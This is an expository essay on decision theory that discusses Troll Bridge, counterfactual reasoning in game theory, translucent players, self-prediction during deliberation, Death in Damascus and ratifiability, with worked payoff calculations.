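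In the comments, Paul Christiano doubted the sketch. He asked what would happen if a trader with 90 per cent of the market's initial wealth were determined to make the agent cross. Demski answered that if prices jump to certainty whenever a proof appears, a proof that crossing is bad would ruin that trader at once. Demski agreed that the matter needed checking.

A follow-up post, *passing troll bridge*, found that both men were partly right. In the version where prices jump to certainty, the agent probably does refuse to cross. The standard version appears vulnerable too, because a trader can buy unlimited shares in a proven statement without risk. A small trader who has been waiting for the proof can therefore overwhelm a rich one.

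The post closes this loophole by limiting how many shares a trader can move at a time. It then adds a wealthy trader that keeps the estimated value of crossing slightly above the value of staying. Anyone who bets against this trader loses money on average, because the agent keeps crossing safely. The agent therefore seems to keep crossing forever, but the argument relies on an unproved claim about gamblers with unequal bankrolls and assumes that proofs of safe crossings arrive at least as quickly as proofs of explosions. The author calls the solution "horribly hacky" and expects a proper one not to need exploration.

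The post *musings on exploration* argues that Troll Bridge is an unfair problem and that such failures reveal little about the agent. An agent learns what its actions cause by experimenting, so a troll that punishes experiments could defeat almost any learner. A human who tried the bridge out of curiosity might also learn never to cross.

Demski accepts this for agents that learn only by trial and error. If such an agent starts out optimistic, it crosses, is rewarded and keeps crossing. If it starts out pessimistic, it crosses only to explore, and the troll punishes it, which confirms its pessimism. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he uses two tests to separate such cases from the real problem. The agent must refuse to cross whatever it believed at the start, and there must still be a sense in which it could have crossed safely. The logical versions of the problem pass both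 tests. A troll that punishes only exploration fails the first, and a troll that punishes every crossing fails the second, since no way of reasoning would get the agent across safely.

### Whether refusing is a mistake

Demski accepts the logical agent's decision but not its reasons. The agent can't prove that PA is consistent, so it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain there would be an explosion. It also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He thinks the probabilistic agent's decision is itself wrong, because the agent turns down a good bet.

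He illustrates the mistake with a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so she decides against the move. A reader replied that her reasoning can be sensible, because a player whose form varies from day to day should be wary of moves that appeal to her mainly on bad days.

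Demski conceded the point and narrowed his complaint. A player who has independent reason to think a move is bad may expect more blunders to follow it. But if her only reason to expect those blunders is that the move is bad, she should not count them against the move. He thinks the probabilistic agent reasons in this circular way. He is less sure that the logical agent does, because it never takes a risk and so has some independent reason to think that a copy of it on the bridge has gone wrong.

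Other readers defended the agent. One argued that it correctly understands what kind of agent it is, because its code really would have it cross only if PA were inconsistent. On this view, the agent is hardly to blame if it demands certainty before acting and certainty is not available. Another agreed that the inference is correct, but only for an outside observer, which is the position the professor's neighbour was in. An observer who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, while the agent itself should consider only what its crossing would cause.

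The defence is strongest for the logical agent. A prediction about a fixed program can be accurate even if the program would do better with different code, and B is accurate. But the probabilistic agent is supposed to be choosing between its options, and it rejects crossing because of a defect that it has no evidence of having and suspects only when it supposes that it crosses.

### Ways across the bridge

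Abandoning the chicken rule would not solve the problem, because the agent would again be open to the spurious proofs the rule was meant to block. Fixing the copy's choice in advance works better, at least when the troll cares only whether PA is consistent. If a program is hard-coded to cross, its crossing is no sign of faulty logic. An agent that imagined this program in its place would keep its ordinary credence that PA is consistent, and would cross if that credence was above one half. If the troll instead demands a good reason for crossing, the imagined program fails because it has no reason. The agent then stays put, even if the troll would have accepted the agent's own reason.

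Demski says that an agent can pass Troll Bridge if it has any way of evaluating acts other than conditioning on them. Such an agent could accept a proof of B and still expect 10 from crossing. Eisenstat originally presented the problem as an argument for CDT in this broad sense. Demski resisted that argument because he believes that an agent whose estimates of its acts differ from its conditional expectations is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets it will accept but is sure to lose money on overall. By 2021 Demski reported that Eisenstat had come to agree with him.

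He proposes as a compromise that the two kinds of estimate should agree in reality but be allowed to differ inside a supposition. For example, suppose the agent expects 10 from crossing on both estimates. Under the Löbian argument's supposition that B has a proof, the conditional estimate drops to −10, but the separate estimate stays at 10, and the agent acts on that one. Its copy therefore crosses because crossing looks good, which is not a dumb reason. The bridge stays up, so the step from "B is provable" to "B is true" fails. Löb's theorem then gives no proof of B, so the conditional estimate doesn't have to drop in reality.

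One could design a troll that also punishes agents for acting on the separate estimate when the two disagree. Demski thinks this would spoil the problem, because the troll would punish everyone who departs from EDT, and followers of EDT don't cross anyway.

The hard part is explaining why the two estimates should agree in reality if nothing forces them to. Demski suggests deriving the separate estimate from conditional bets, which return the stake if their condition is not met. A trader who trusted the proof of B could bet that the bridge will explode if the agent crosses. The trader would get the stake back if the agent stayed and lose it if the agent crossed safely, so these bets would not push the market's estimate toward the proof's conclusion. The approach gives up the usual formula for conditional probability even where it is well defined, which Demski calls a radical step. He had not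 worked out a theory with the properties he wanted, and described the proposal as work in progress.

The self-predicting agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* are instead uncertain which policy they are running, so they can condition on an act they don't end up taking without supposing anything impossible. But Demski's probabilistic agent also conditions on acts, and that is how it comes to distrust its copy. If a self-predicting agent learned to reason about proofs and believe their conclusions, its uncertainty about its own policy might not be enough to make it cross the bridge.

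## A player in the prisoner's dilemma who asks what she would believe had she chosen otherwise

Self-predicting agents are unsure what they will do, but game theorists usually model every player as certain of what she will do. To judge whether her choice is rational given her beliefs about the other players, theorists have to settle what she would have believed had she chosen differently.

Their standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that Ruth and Tom play it once, choosing separately, with these payoffs:

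| | Tom cooperates | Tom defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth cooperates | 3 each | Ruth 0, Tom 4 |
| Ruth defects | Ruth 4, Tom 0 | 1 each |

### A model made of states

Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the usual model as a set of states, each of which fixes what every player chooses and which states each player considers possible. A player believes whatever holds in all the states she considers possible. She makes the same choice in all of them, so she is never uncertain about her own choice. Bonanno takes "chooses" to mean that she has irrevocably made up her mind.

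Suppose a model has two states. In one, Ruth and Tom both cooperate, and in the other they both defect. In each state, Ruth considers only that state possible. If both cooperate, she is certain that they do and that she will get 3. To judge whether her choice is rational, we also need to know what she thinks she would get by defecting. But she rules out the only state in which she defects, so the model doesn't specify this payoff. As the economist Robert Aumann put it, deciding means comparing alternatives, and in a game this includes asking what others would do if you did something you are not doing.

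Game theorists can fill the gap with a rule that picks out, for any state and any choice, the nearest state in which the player makes that choice. The idea comes from Robert Stalnaker's and David Lewis's theories of conditionals, which leave open what counts as nearest. Bonanno illustrates the difficulty with a comic strip in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son answers that he probably would, because a fire on the bridge is more likely than all his friends going mad at once. He assumes that his imagined friends are acting sensibly, as the professor assumed of his imagined self.

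The same choice arises with Ruth. Suppose she defects because she is sure that Tom will, and she wonders about cooperating. If her cooperating copy shares her belief about Tom, it is irrational, because it gets 0 when it could have had 1. Bonanno points out that the copy must therefore differ from Ruth in either its rationality or its beliefs. Believing that Tom will cooperate wouldn't make the copy rational, because defecting scores one point more whatever Tom does. The copy would have to believe that Tom's choice somehow depends on its own, which Ruth doesn't believe.

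### Holding her beliefs about Tom fixed

The standard solution lets the copy be irrational. Aumann's definition of rational choice, from 1987, compares a player's options using a single set of beliefs about the other players. If *p* is Ruth's credence that Tom will cooperate, she expects

3*p* from cooperating and 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1 from defecting,

so she should defect whatever *p* is.

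Hyun Song Shin made the assumption behind this calculation explicit. In his model, the nearest state in which a player chooses differently is one where she is certain of her new choice and has the same credences as before about everyone else's. These are the right beliefs for avoiding the professor's mistake, because a cooperating copy has to know that it is cooperating but can't infer anything about Tom from that.

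The usual justification is that the players choose independently, so Ruth can't change Tom's choice by changing hers. Oliver Board defined rationality in terms of what a player believes her choices would cause, and proved that his definition agrees with Aumann's exactly when players believe their choices are independent. Whether a player is rational in this sense depends on her beliefs, even if they are wrong. Bonanno imagines someone who needs hot water and faces two taps with their labels swapped. Turning the tap marked "cold" would give her hot water, but she isn't irrational for turning the one marked "hot".

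Bonanno denies that rationality requires Ruth to hold her beliefs about Tom fixed. Two choices can be correlated without either causing the other, if they have a common cause. Aumann himself allowed that a third player might expect two others to act alike because they went to the same business school. Wolfgang Spohn uses common causes to defend a kind of equilibrium in which both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate. Bonanno concludes that Ruth could believe Tom will match whatever she does, and that this belief might be farfetched but need not be irrational.

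The business school example only partly supports him. Aumann's third player is an outside observer who doesn't know how the other two are reasoning. If Ruth and Tom went to the same school, Ruth can use her own reasoning as evidence about his before she acts. According to the tickle defence, her act then gives her no further evidence about Tom, so her credence about what he will do is again the same for both of her options.

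### Translucent players

A simpler reason for Ruth's beliefs about Tom to vary with her choice is that Tom might notice what she is planning. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, imagine two firms that are each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward, and being sued carries a large penalty. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. A firm that thinks the other would respond to a leak by suing may do better not to sue. Halpern and Pass call such players *translucent*, in contrast to the opaque players of standard theory. Programs that read each other's source code are an extreme case.

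Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, give each player a separate set of beliefs for every pair consisting of the act she intends and the act she performs. Suppose Ruth intends to cooperate and is certain that Tom will too. She also thinks that if she switched to defecting, Tom would detect it with probability *d* and defect in response. Cooperating is worth 3 to her. Defecting is worth

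(1 − *d*) × 4 + *d* × 1 = 4 − 3*d*,

so cooperating is at least as good when *d* is 1/3 or more.

She may start out less sure that Tom will cooperate. If her credence that he will is *p* when she doesn't switch, it falls to (1 − *d*)*p* when she does. Cooperating is then worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 1 + 3(1 − *d*)*p*, so cooperating is at least as good when *dp* is at least 1/3. If *p* is 1/2, the detection probability *d* must be at least 2/3. If *p* is below 1/3, even certain detection isn't enough, because Tom will probably defect anyway.

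Capraro and Halpern use this model to explain why people often cooperate in experiments. In their version, a cooperator pays a cost *c* to give the other player a benefit *b*, and cooperating is rational when *dpb* is at least *c*. (Adding one point to every payoff gives Ruth's game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1.) This condition is easier to meet when the benefit is larger or the cost smaller, and experimenters do find more cooperation in those cases. But participants usually play anonymously through computers, where nobody can see them hesitate or blush. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, where others do notice such signs, and concede that these beliefs are arguably inappropriate in the laboratory. So their explanation could show that participants choose rationally given their beliefs, but not that those beliefs are reasonable.

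Translucency doesn't require Ruth to infer that her defecting copy had a good reason to defect. She only expects Tom to react to a leak or a guilty look caused by her switching. An intervention that set her act to defection would still produce these effects, so a follower of CDT could cooperate for the same reason.

### Whether the copy must be rational

If a player's beliefs about others can vary freely with her own choice, it is hard to show that she is irrational. Halpern and Pass show that some set of beliefs will justify a choice unless its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative. Defecting passes this test, and so does cooperating, since cooperating can bring as much as 3 and defecting as little as 1.

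Halpern and Pass then ask what players will do if everyone is rational and expects the others to be. Each player must believe that all the other players would still be rational even if she switched strategies, that they believe the same about everyone else, and so on. They deliberately leave the player herself out of this requirement, because she has no reason to believe that a strategy she switched to would be rational. She could believe this about every switch only if all her strategies were rational given her beliefs.

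The remark is about a definition, but it contradicts the third step of the argument about the copy, which infers that a copy who takes *a* judged *a* to be best. Suppose Ruth thinks Tom would detect a switch with probability 1/2. Cooperating is then worth 3 to her, and defecting is worth 2.5. If she had to assume that a copy who defects is also choosing rationally by these estimates, defecting would have to be worth at least 3. An agent that assumed every copy was rational could never rate one option below another.

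Halpern and Pass also separate what a player thinks would happen if she switched from what she would think after switching. A cautious player judges a reckless strategy cautiously, but in the state where she actually follows it, she may be reckless and judge the odds differently. Suppose Ruth's defecting copy is reckless and puts the probability of detection at only 1/10. The copy expects 4 − 0.3 = 3.7 from defecting, while Ruth expects 2.5. Ruth's choice depends on her own estimate, and she can accept that the copy disagrees. The copy's confidence would matter only through its effects, for instance if it made the copy careless and easier to catch.

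Eduardo Zambrano proposed a rule that relies on the copy's beliefs instead. To decide whether a player was right not to switch, his rule compares both acts using the beliefs she would have had if she had switched. Bonanno shows where this leads in a game in which each player can yield or stand firm:

| | Other player yields | Other player stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for yielding | 2 | 1 |
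| Payoff for standing firm | 4 | 0 |

The player stands firm and expects the other to do the same, so she expects to get 0 when yielding would get her 1. If she had yielded, she would have believed that the other player was yielding too. Under that belief, standing firm would get her 4 and yielding would get her 2. She is therefore rational to stand firm under Zambrano's rule, even though her actual belief implies that yielding would get her one point more.

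The rule goes wrong because the player has no reason to accept her copy's belief about her opponent, since she learns nothing about her opponent by imagining that she yields. If the copy has to share her beliefs about her opponent, the rule agrees with Aumann's definition, but then consulting the copy makes no difference. Asking what one would believe after deciding can still be a useful check on one's plans, which is the idea behind ratifiability.

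### Can a deliberator predict herself?

In all these models, the player already knows her own choice. If Levi is right that deliberation crowds out prediction, the models can't describe a player who is still deciding. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of Levi's claim. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent does not assign probability 0 or 1 to any of her options. The strong thesis is that she assigns them no probabilities at all. The chicken rule imposes something like the weak thesis on a program.

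Bonanno favours models of what a player believes before she chooses. In these models, she has beliefs about what will happen if she cooperates and what will happen if she defects, but none about which she will do. Her later choice is rational if it was the best one according to those beliefs. We can therefore judge it without a counterfactual about an act she has ruled out, so we don't need to imagine a copy of her that decided differently.

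The main argument for the strong thesis concerns betting. On a common view, an agent's bets measure her credences, so if her credence in rain is 0.6, she will pay up to 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains. Spohn argued that bets can't measure her credences about her own acts. Suppose she values act B at 4 points more than act A, and someone offers her a bet on her doing A that costs 10 points and returns 15. The bet rewards her for doing A, so she can accept it, do A and gain 5 points, which is more than the 4 she loses by not doing B. If the bet costs 4 and returns 6, she would gain only 2 and should refuse. The ratio of price to return is the same in both cases, so it can't measure her credence that she will do A.

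Rabinowicz replies that the agent should take the larger bet only if she is confident that she would then do A. Spohn seems to assume that she is certain of this because she is certain of being rational. But if an agent were certain of being rational and could work out which act was best, she would be certain which act she was going to perform. That would violate the weak thesis, which Spohn presumably accepts.

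Levi takes the argument further. Suppose Ruth prefers defecting and someone offers her a bet that she will defect. She can accept the bet and then defect, so she should be willing to pay up to the full amount it returns. Her betting rate on defection is therefore 1. If this rate is also her credence, she is certain she will defect. By the weak thesis, cooperating is then no longer one of her options. The same would be true of any act she judged inferior, so a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that Ruth has credences about her options.

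Levi's argument and the argument about the copy both assume that a rational agent does what she judges best. In the argument about the copy, this assumption makes copies that take bad acts seem wise, but Levi uses it to conclude that such copies are impossible unless the agent gives up predicting her own choice.

Rabinowicz objects that Ruth's willingness to defect and take the bet does not show that she would take the bet by itself. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but won't accelerate if he has any doubt that he will change lanes. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) replies that Ruth controls both whether she takes the bet and whether she defects. If she doubts that she will defect after taking the bet, then defecting is not up to her, and she is predicting what she will do rather than deliberating about it.

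This reply preserves the betting rate of 1, but Levi agrees that the rate would not measure how strongly Ruth believes she will defect. He also says he never meant to call credences about one's own options incoherent. An agent could have them, but they would be a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that plays no part in deliberation. This claim is much weaker than the slogan suggests. Rabinowicz thinks the argument shows only that bets are a poor measure of credence when offering the bet changes what the agent is likely to do.

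In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects the betting argument and several others, and suggests many theoretical uses for credences about one's options. One possible use is in Skyrms's account, mentioned earlier, of an agent who gradually becomes surer that she will take one box. According to Vavova's summary, Hájek thinks Levi's thesis conflicts with mainstream commitments in epistemology and decision theory and has only bad arguments in its favour.

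Giving up credences in one's own acts might cause fewer problems than it seems. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could have the conditional credences that EDT needs without having any credence in the acts. Game theorists often assume that it is common knowledge that all players are rational, which implies that each player knows she will not make an irrational choice. Rabinowicz reports Frederic Schick's proposal to require only that each player believes the *others* are rational, and so on for their beliefs about one another. Halpern and Pass restrict their requirement in the same way. Rabinowicz is less sure what would replace the assumption that players start with a shared set of probabilities for every combination of acts, including their own.

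### Knowing what one will do by deciding

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think the disagreement is largely about words. If a credence is a disposition to bet, as it was for Frank Ramsey, then an agent has none about the act she is choosing, because betting on that act just changes the reward for doing it. But an agent who does have such credences is easy to describe. Liu and Price imagine a man with a digital assistant that estimates how likely he is to do various things, and they treat the two as one agent, which can have a credence in an act while the man is still choosing it.

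They find that Joyce and Levi agree, more importantly, that a deliberating agent doesn't find out what she will do by studying herself. Joyce allows her to have beliefs about her own acts, but these need not fit her past behaviour and are closely tied to her intentions. The point holds whether such states are called beliefs or, as Ramsey would have called them, intentions.

Liu and Price explain this with an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks Ruth whether she believed yesterday that it would rain, she tries to remember what she thought. But if they ask whether she believes it is raining now, she looks out of the window, so she answers a question about her mind by considering the weather. In the same way, if they ask whether she will cooperate, she can answer by considering whether to cooperate. Once she decides, she knows what she will do because she has made up her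 mind, not because she has predicted it.

This applies only to the choice at hand. Ramsey noted that a person can ask whether she will be able to keep something up, but only by dissociating herself from her future self. A recovering gambler deciding whether to walk past a casino tomorrow should consider how often he has gone in before. Itzhak Gilboa similarly suggests that we treat a later decision as a different agent's.

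These philosophers' view bears on whose beliefs the copy has, though none of them discusses imagined copies. Ruth's defecting copy knows from its own decision that it is defecting. Ruth hasn't made that decision, so she can't know this in the same way. She knows it only because she has supposed that the copy defects.

The copy's belief that defecting is best is not Ruth's either. To find out whether she thinks defecting is best, Ruth has to consider the payoffs and how likely Tom is to notice. If she instead infers that she must think so because a version of her does, she is trying to discover a fact about herself when she should be working out whether defecting is best.

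It also matters that the copy acts by choice rather than by accident. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, describes someone who will be rewarded for closing her eyes unintentionally and punished for closing them on purpose. She can't make herself close them unintentionally, so she keeps them open. If she supposes only that she closes them, she will probably imagine doing so by accident and collecting the reward. This makes closing her eyes look attractive, even though the copy who gets the reward didn't choose to close them.

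Schwarz argues that a description of an option should contain nothing about the world that the agent is unsure of. Someone who finds an unfamiliar berry that might be poisonous can consider eating *it*, but she shouldn't consider eating *a harmless blueberry*. The same standard would exclude the professor's favourable view of slashing his tyres. When he supposes that his copy had a good reason, he treats the option as slashing them *in an emergency*, but he can only choose to slash them.

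### When a player doesn't know her own credences

Looking at the weather tells Ruth whether she believes it is raining, but it may not tell her whether her credence in rain is 0.6 or 0.7. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, argue that agents are often unsure of their own credences, and that this can make ordinary decision theory recommend bets they are bound to lose. Their example is Jane, whose credence in rain is exactly one half. She is unsure of this, and has only a credence of one half that her credence in rain is one half. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence in rain is *not* one half and costs her $1 if it is. The expected value is

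(0.5 × 2) − (0.5 × 1) = $0.50,

so she accepts. But she is certain to lose, because the credence on which she is betting is one she actually has.

Isaacs and Levinstein propose that a decision theory should evaluate acts conditional on the agent's actual credences, values and available acts, whether or not she knows what they are. They call such theories "self-confident". A self-confident theory recommends that Jane refuse the bet, because it disregards every possibility in which her credence in rain differs from her actual one. The drawback is that Jane can't always tell what the theory recommends. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that every decision theory has this drawback if agents don't fully know their own minds.

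For such an agent, a copy's belief could be evidence about her own. Suppose Ruth's real credence that Tom would detect a switch is 1/2, but she thinks her credence might be 1/10. Cooperating is better if it is 1/2, and defecting is better if it is 1/10. She knows that she usually acts on her credences, whatever they are, so if she supposes that she defects, she can infer that her credence was probably 1/10. This doesn't yet give her a reason to defect, because it is evidence only about her own mind, not about Tom. But suppose her credences are sensitive to small signs of whether Tom is paying attention, which she can't consciously identify. A credence of 1/10 would then be evidence that he isn't looking, which would count in favour of defecting under EDT. Ruth's hunch would play the same role as the emergency in the professor's case.

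A self-confident version of EDT blocks the inference. Under this version, Ruth considers only copies whose credence is 1/2, like hers, and assigns defecting a value of 2.5 and cooperating a value of 3. This in effect extends the tickle defence to people who can't feel the tickle. But it doesn't help if the hidden signs influence what Ruth does without affecting her credences, as with the professor who unconsciously registers emergencies. Her copy could then share all her beliefs and still defect because Tom was looking away.

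## Death in Damascus, where the imagined chooser regrets the choice

If Ruth's choice has no bearing on Tom's, her copy's beliefs about him can't affect which act is better. In other problems, the best act depends on something that the agent's decision is evidence about. If she imagines having decided, she may find that her copy wishes it had decided differently.

The best-known example is an old story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes their version. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper add that Death's appointment book is based on predictions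 made weeks before, and that a person dies only if the book names the city he is in.

Suppose that a traveller in Damascus knows all this, and that Death predicts correctly nine times in ten whichever city she chooses. Survival is worth 10 to her, death is worth 0, and going to Aleppo costs 1. Let *p* be her credence that she will choose Damascus. Her credence that Death will be in Damascus is then

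0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*.

If she follows CDT, she holds this credence fixed while she compares the cities:

Damascus: 10 × (0.9 − 0.8*p*) = 9 − 8*p*

Aleppo: 10 × (0.1 + 0.8*p*) − 1 = 8*p*

| Credence that she will choose Damascus | Credence that Death is in Damascus | Value of Damascus | Value of Aleppo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 8 |
| 3/4 | 0.7 | 3 | 6 |
| 9/16 | 0.55 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
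| 1/2 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 9 | 0 |

The top row shows the beliefs of a copy that has decided on Damascus, and the bottom row shows those of a copy that has decided on Aleppo. Each copy thinks the city it didn't choose is much better.

EDT gives a stable recommendation, which is to stay. Conditional on staying, the traveller has a one-in-ten chance of surviving, which is worth 1. Conditional on leaving, she has the same chance but has also paid for the journey, so leaving is worth 0. FDT also recommends staying, because it treats Death's prediction as varying with the output of her decision procedure.

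### Asking the copy to agree

Richard Jeffrey proposed a test in 1983 that Damascus and Aleppo both fail. A *ratifiable* act is one that has the highest expected value by the credences the agent would have if she had finally decided on it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this precise. Let the states K be the possible facts that the agent cannot influence, such as where Death will be. The value of an act *b*, by the credences of a copy that has decided on *a*, is

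U(*b* | *a*) = Σ P(K | *a*) × V(*b* and K),

where the sum runs over the states. The act *a* is ratifiable if U(*a* | *a*) is at least as high as U(*b* | *a*) for every alternative *b*.

The formula uses both kinds of supposition. The agent conditions on *a* to work out what the copy would believe about the world, then holds those beliefs fixed while comparing the acts, as in an intervention. The five-step argument rests on the assumption that a copy who takes *a* must judge *a* best. The agent can use Jeffrey's test to check whether it would.

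Jeffrey wanted the test to stop followers of EDT from taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Whichever choice a copy has made, it thinks taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, so only taking both is ratifiable.

In Death in Damascus, the test rejects every option, and the traveller can't solve the problem by following her copy's advice. The copy that has decided to stay in Damascus recommends Aleppo, because its decision is evidence that Death is in Damascus. But if she follows this advice, her decision to go to Aleppo is evidence that Death is there, so the advice is no longer good.

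The traveller's copy has learned only what it decided, whereas a friend who had read Death's appointment book would know where Death will be. She should listen to that friend, just as the professor should act on last night's note. Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, likewise recommends following a friend who shares your credences and values but has learned more.

Her predicament also casts doubt on the first premise of the five-step argument, "I always take the act I judge best". Skyrms proves that if an agent knows she will maximise expected value by her final credences, and knows how she will break ties, then she knows she will choose a ratifiable act. The traveller has no ratifiable act, so she can't know both of these things about herself. If she doesn't know how she will break ties and expects no further news, she can be sure she will maximise only if her credence that Death is in Damascus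 is exactly 0.55. If Damascus looked even slightly better, she would know she was going to stay, and Aleppo would then look better. She might always do what she judges best without knowing it, but the five-step argument works only if she knows it.

### Deliberating to a tie

An agent could refuse to learn from its own leanings until it has acted, but this can lose it money. *Death in Damascus*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, adds a ticket that costs $1 and pays $11 if the traveller survives. An agent that follows CDT without revising its beliefs as it decides will buy the ticket. Once it has chosen a city, it will realise that Death is almost certainly there too and that the ticket is nearly worthless, so it will sell the ticket back for a cent.

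Skyrms's model of gradual deliberation, which the tickle defence used for Newcomb's problem, makes these revisions part of the decision. Suppose that at each step the traveller adds 1/32 of the difference in value to *p* and then compares the cities again:

new *p* = *p* + (value of Damascus − value of Aleppo) / 32 = *p* + (9 − 16*p*) / 32.

If she begins at 1/2, Damascus looks better by one point and *p* rises to about 0.531. Damascus then looks better by half a point, and *p* rises to about 0.547. Each step halves the remaining distance to 9/16, where the two cities look equally good and she has no reason to revise *p* further. She would approach the same point if she began certain of either city.

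If the steps are too large, deliberation may never settle. If she added 1/8 of the difference instead, *p* would alternate between 1/2 and 5/8 forever. Armendt notes that deliberation in separate steps can swing back and forth like this, while continuous deliberation always settles in this problem. Steps that shrink over time can also guarantee that deliberation settles.

At the tie, she still has to choose a city. Armendt compares his own answer with those of Arntzenius and James Joyce. Joyce holds that she should act on her estimates only once they reflect all the free evidence about what her acts would cause. Her own deliberation keeps supplying such evidence until she reaches the tie, and then she may pick either city. Armendt thinks CDT gives correct advice at every stage, given what she believes then. If thinking longer has drawbacks, she can reasonably stop early and take the act that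 looks best. He agrees that "just pick" is a good rule of thumb for anyone who can see that more thought would end in a tie.

Picking is more complicated when one option carries a penalty. If the traveller knows that she will pick by tossing a fair coin, *p* is 1/2 and Damascus looks better by a point, so she no longer has a tie to break. To keep the tie, she would need either a method that selects Damascus with probability 9/16 or no firm view about how she will pick. Whatever method she uses, once she knows the result she will wish she were going to the other city, a regret that Joyce and Armendt accept.

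Arntzenius thinks a rational person should never be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. He therefore treats the decision itself as mixed. To decide, in his sense, is to finish deliberating with certain credences about which act she will perform, here 9/16 for Damascus and 7/16 for Aleppo. Once she has these credences, she has no reason to change them. On this view, decision theory assesses her credences rather than her acts, which Arntzenius himself calls odd. The traveller also gets no advice about which road to take.

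### Objections to settling for a tie

Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius puts the wrong value on such a decision. He explains the mistake with a bet about two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat would be fair, and so would a $100 bet that he is a dog. A friend proposes that you bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. You are certain to lose, because Tom's species determines both which bet you make and its result. Averaging the values of the two fair bets would wrongly imply that the friend's proposal is fair too.

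The traveller faces the same trap if Death foresees where she will actually go. At the tie each city has a value of 4.5, so the average is 4.5. But she will survive only one time in ten wherever she ends up, and what she can really expect is

(9/16 × 1) + (7/16 × 0) ≈ 0.56.

Averaging would be legitimate if Death could foresee only the probabilities and a random device then made the choice. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's account, which reaches the tie by a similar process but for a different reason.

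The gap between 4.5 and 0.56 makes another objection, from Arif Ahmed, hard to answer. Suppose that for a small fee the traveller can let a fair coin choose her city, and that Death cannot foresee how it will land. She then survives half the time and pays for the journey half the time, so the coin is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 before the fee. At the tie, CDT also values each city at 4.5, so under CDT she should pay nothing for the coin, even though using it would raise her chance of surviving from one in ten to one in two. Under EDT she should pay up to 3.5.

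*Dicing with death*, a blog post replying to Ahmed, says that his argument neglects deliberation. A follower of CDT can't resolve to stay in Damascus, since leaning towards Damascus would make Aleppo look better. This is correct, but the post adds that she seems bound to end up exactly undecided between the cities and certain that she won't toss the coin, so she still turns down the better odds. Her remaining defence is the one that causal theorists give in Newcomb's problem. The appointment book is already complete, and whichever city it names, the other is safe, and going there directly costs less than going there after paying the fee.

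*Frustration and Delay* describes a related case, in which following CDT means turning down free money. You must choose between two boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000. A brain scan has already predicted which box you will eventually take, and the prize is in the other. You may take a box now, or accept $1,000 and choose a box in five minutes. If you think the million is equally likely to be in either box, CDT values each at $500,000 now. But you expect the scan to have foreseen your later choice, so you expect waiting to bring you an empty box and $1,000. You therefore choose now, and probably get an empty box without the $1,000. The calculation treats your later choice as predictable but your present choice as free to differ from the prediction, although the scan covers both.

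Some critics think CDT recommends plainly foolish acts in unstable problems. In a case by Andy Egan, which Arntzenius adapts, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, so the expected value of pressing is 8.9. But only a psychopath would be likely to press, so once he has decided to, his credence rises to 0.9 and the expected value of pressing falls to −89. Egan objects that CDT tells people like Johnny to do something they confidently expect will make things worse.

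Armendt replies to a similar case that Egan combines CDT's recommendation at one time with the agent's beliefs at a later time. Under CDT, Johnny should not press while he expects pressing to kill him. But if he decides not to press, he has reason to think he is no psychopath, and pressing looks good again. His deliberation settles on a tie between the two options, when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11 and his credence that he will press is 10/99. Arntzenius gives slightly different figures, but with those pressing would still be worth 1. Armendt's reply clears CDT of the inconsistency, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks that Johnny must not press, because a tie permits him to.

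Deliberation that ends in indecision can also be fatal. According to *CDT for reflective agents*, one natural idea is that decision theory should recommend indecision instead of an act in problems like these. But Schwarz imagines a case in which Death predicts correctly only 60 per cent of the time and Death's sister strikes down anyone who ends up unsure what to do. The traveller should surely pick one of the cities, though neither choice is ratifiable. Skyrms similarly suggests that an agent who sees that her problem has no ratifiable act may as well ignore ratifiability and choose the act with the highest expected value by her current credences, despite the regret she foresees.

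### When every choice endorses itself

No copy agrees with its choice in Damascus, but even where a copy does agree, its agreement may not be a good sign. Suppose an agent can take one of two closed boxes, A or B. A perfect predictor puts 100 in box A if he foresees that she will take A, and 10 in box B if he foresees that she will take B. He leaves the other box empty.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
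|---|---|---|
| Copy that has decided on A | 100 | 0 |
| Copy that has decided on B | 0 | 10 |

Both acts are ratifiable. The copy that takes B correctly believes that box A is empty, so by then it could not have done better by switching. But it gets 10, while an agent who takes A gets 100.

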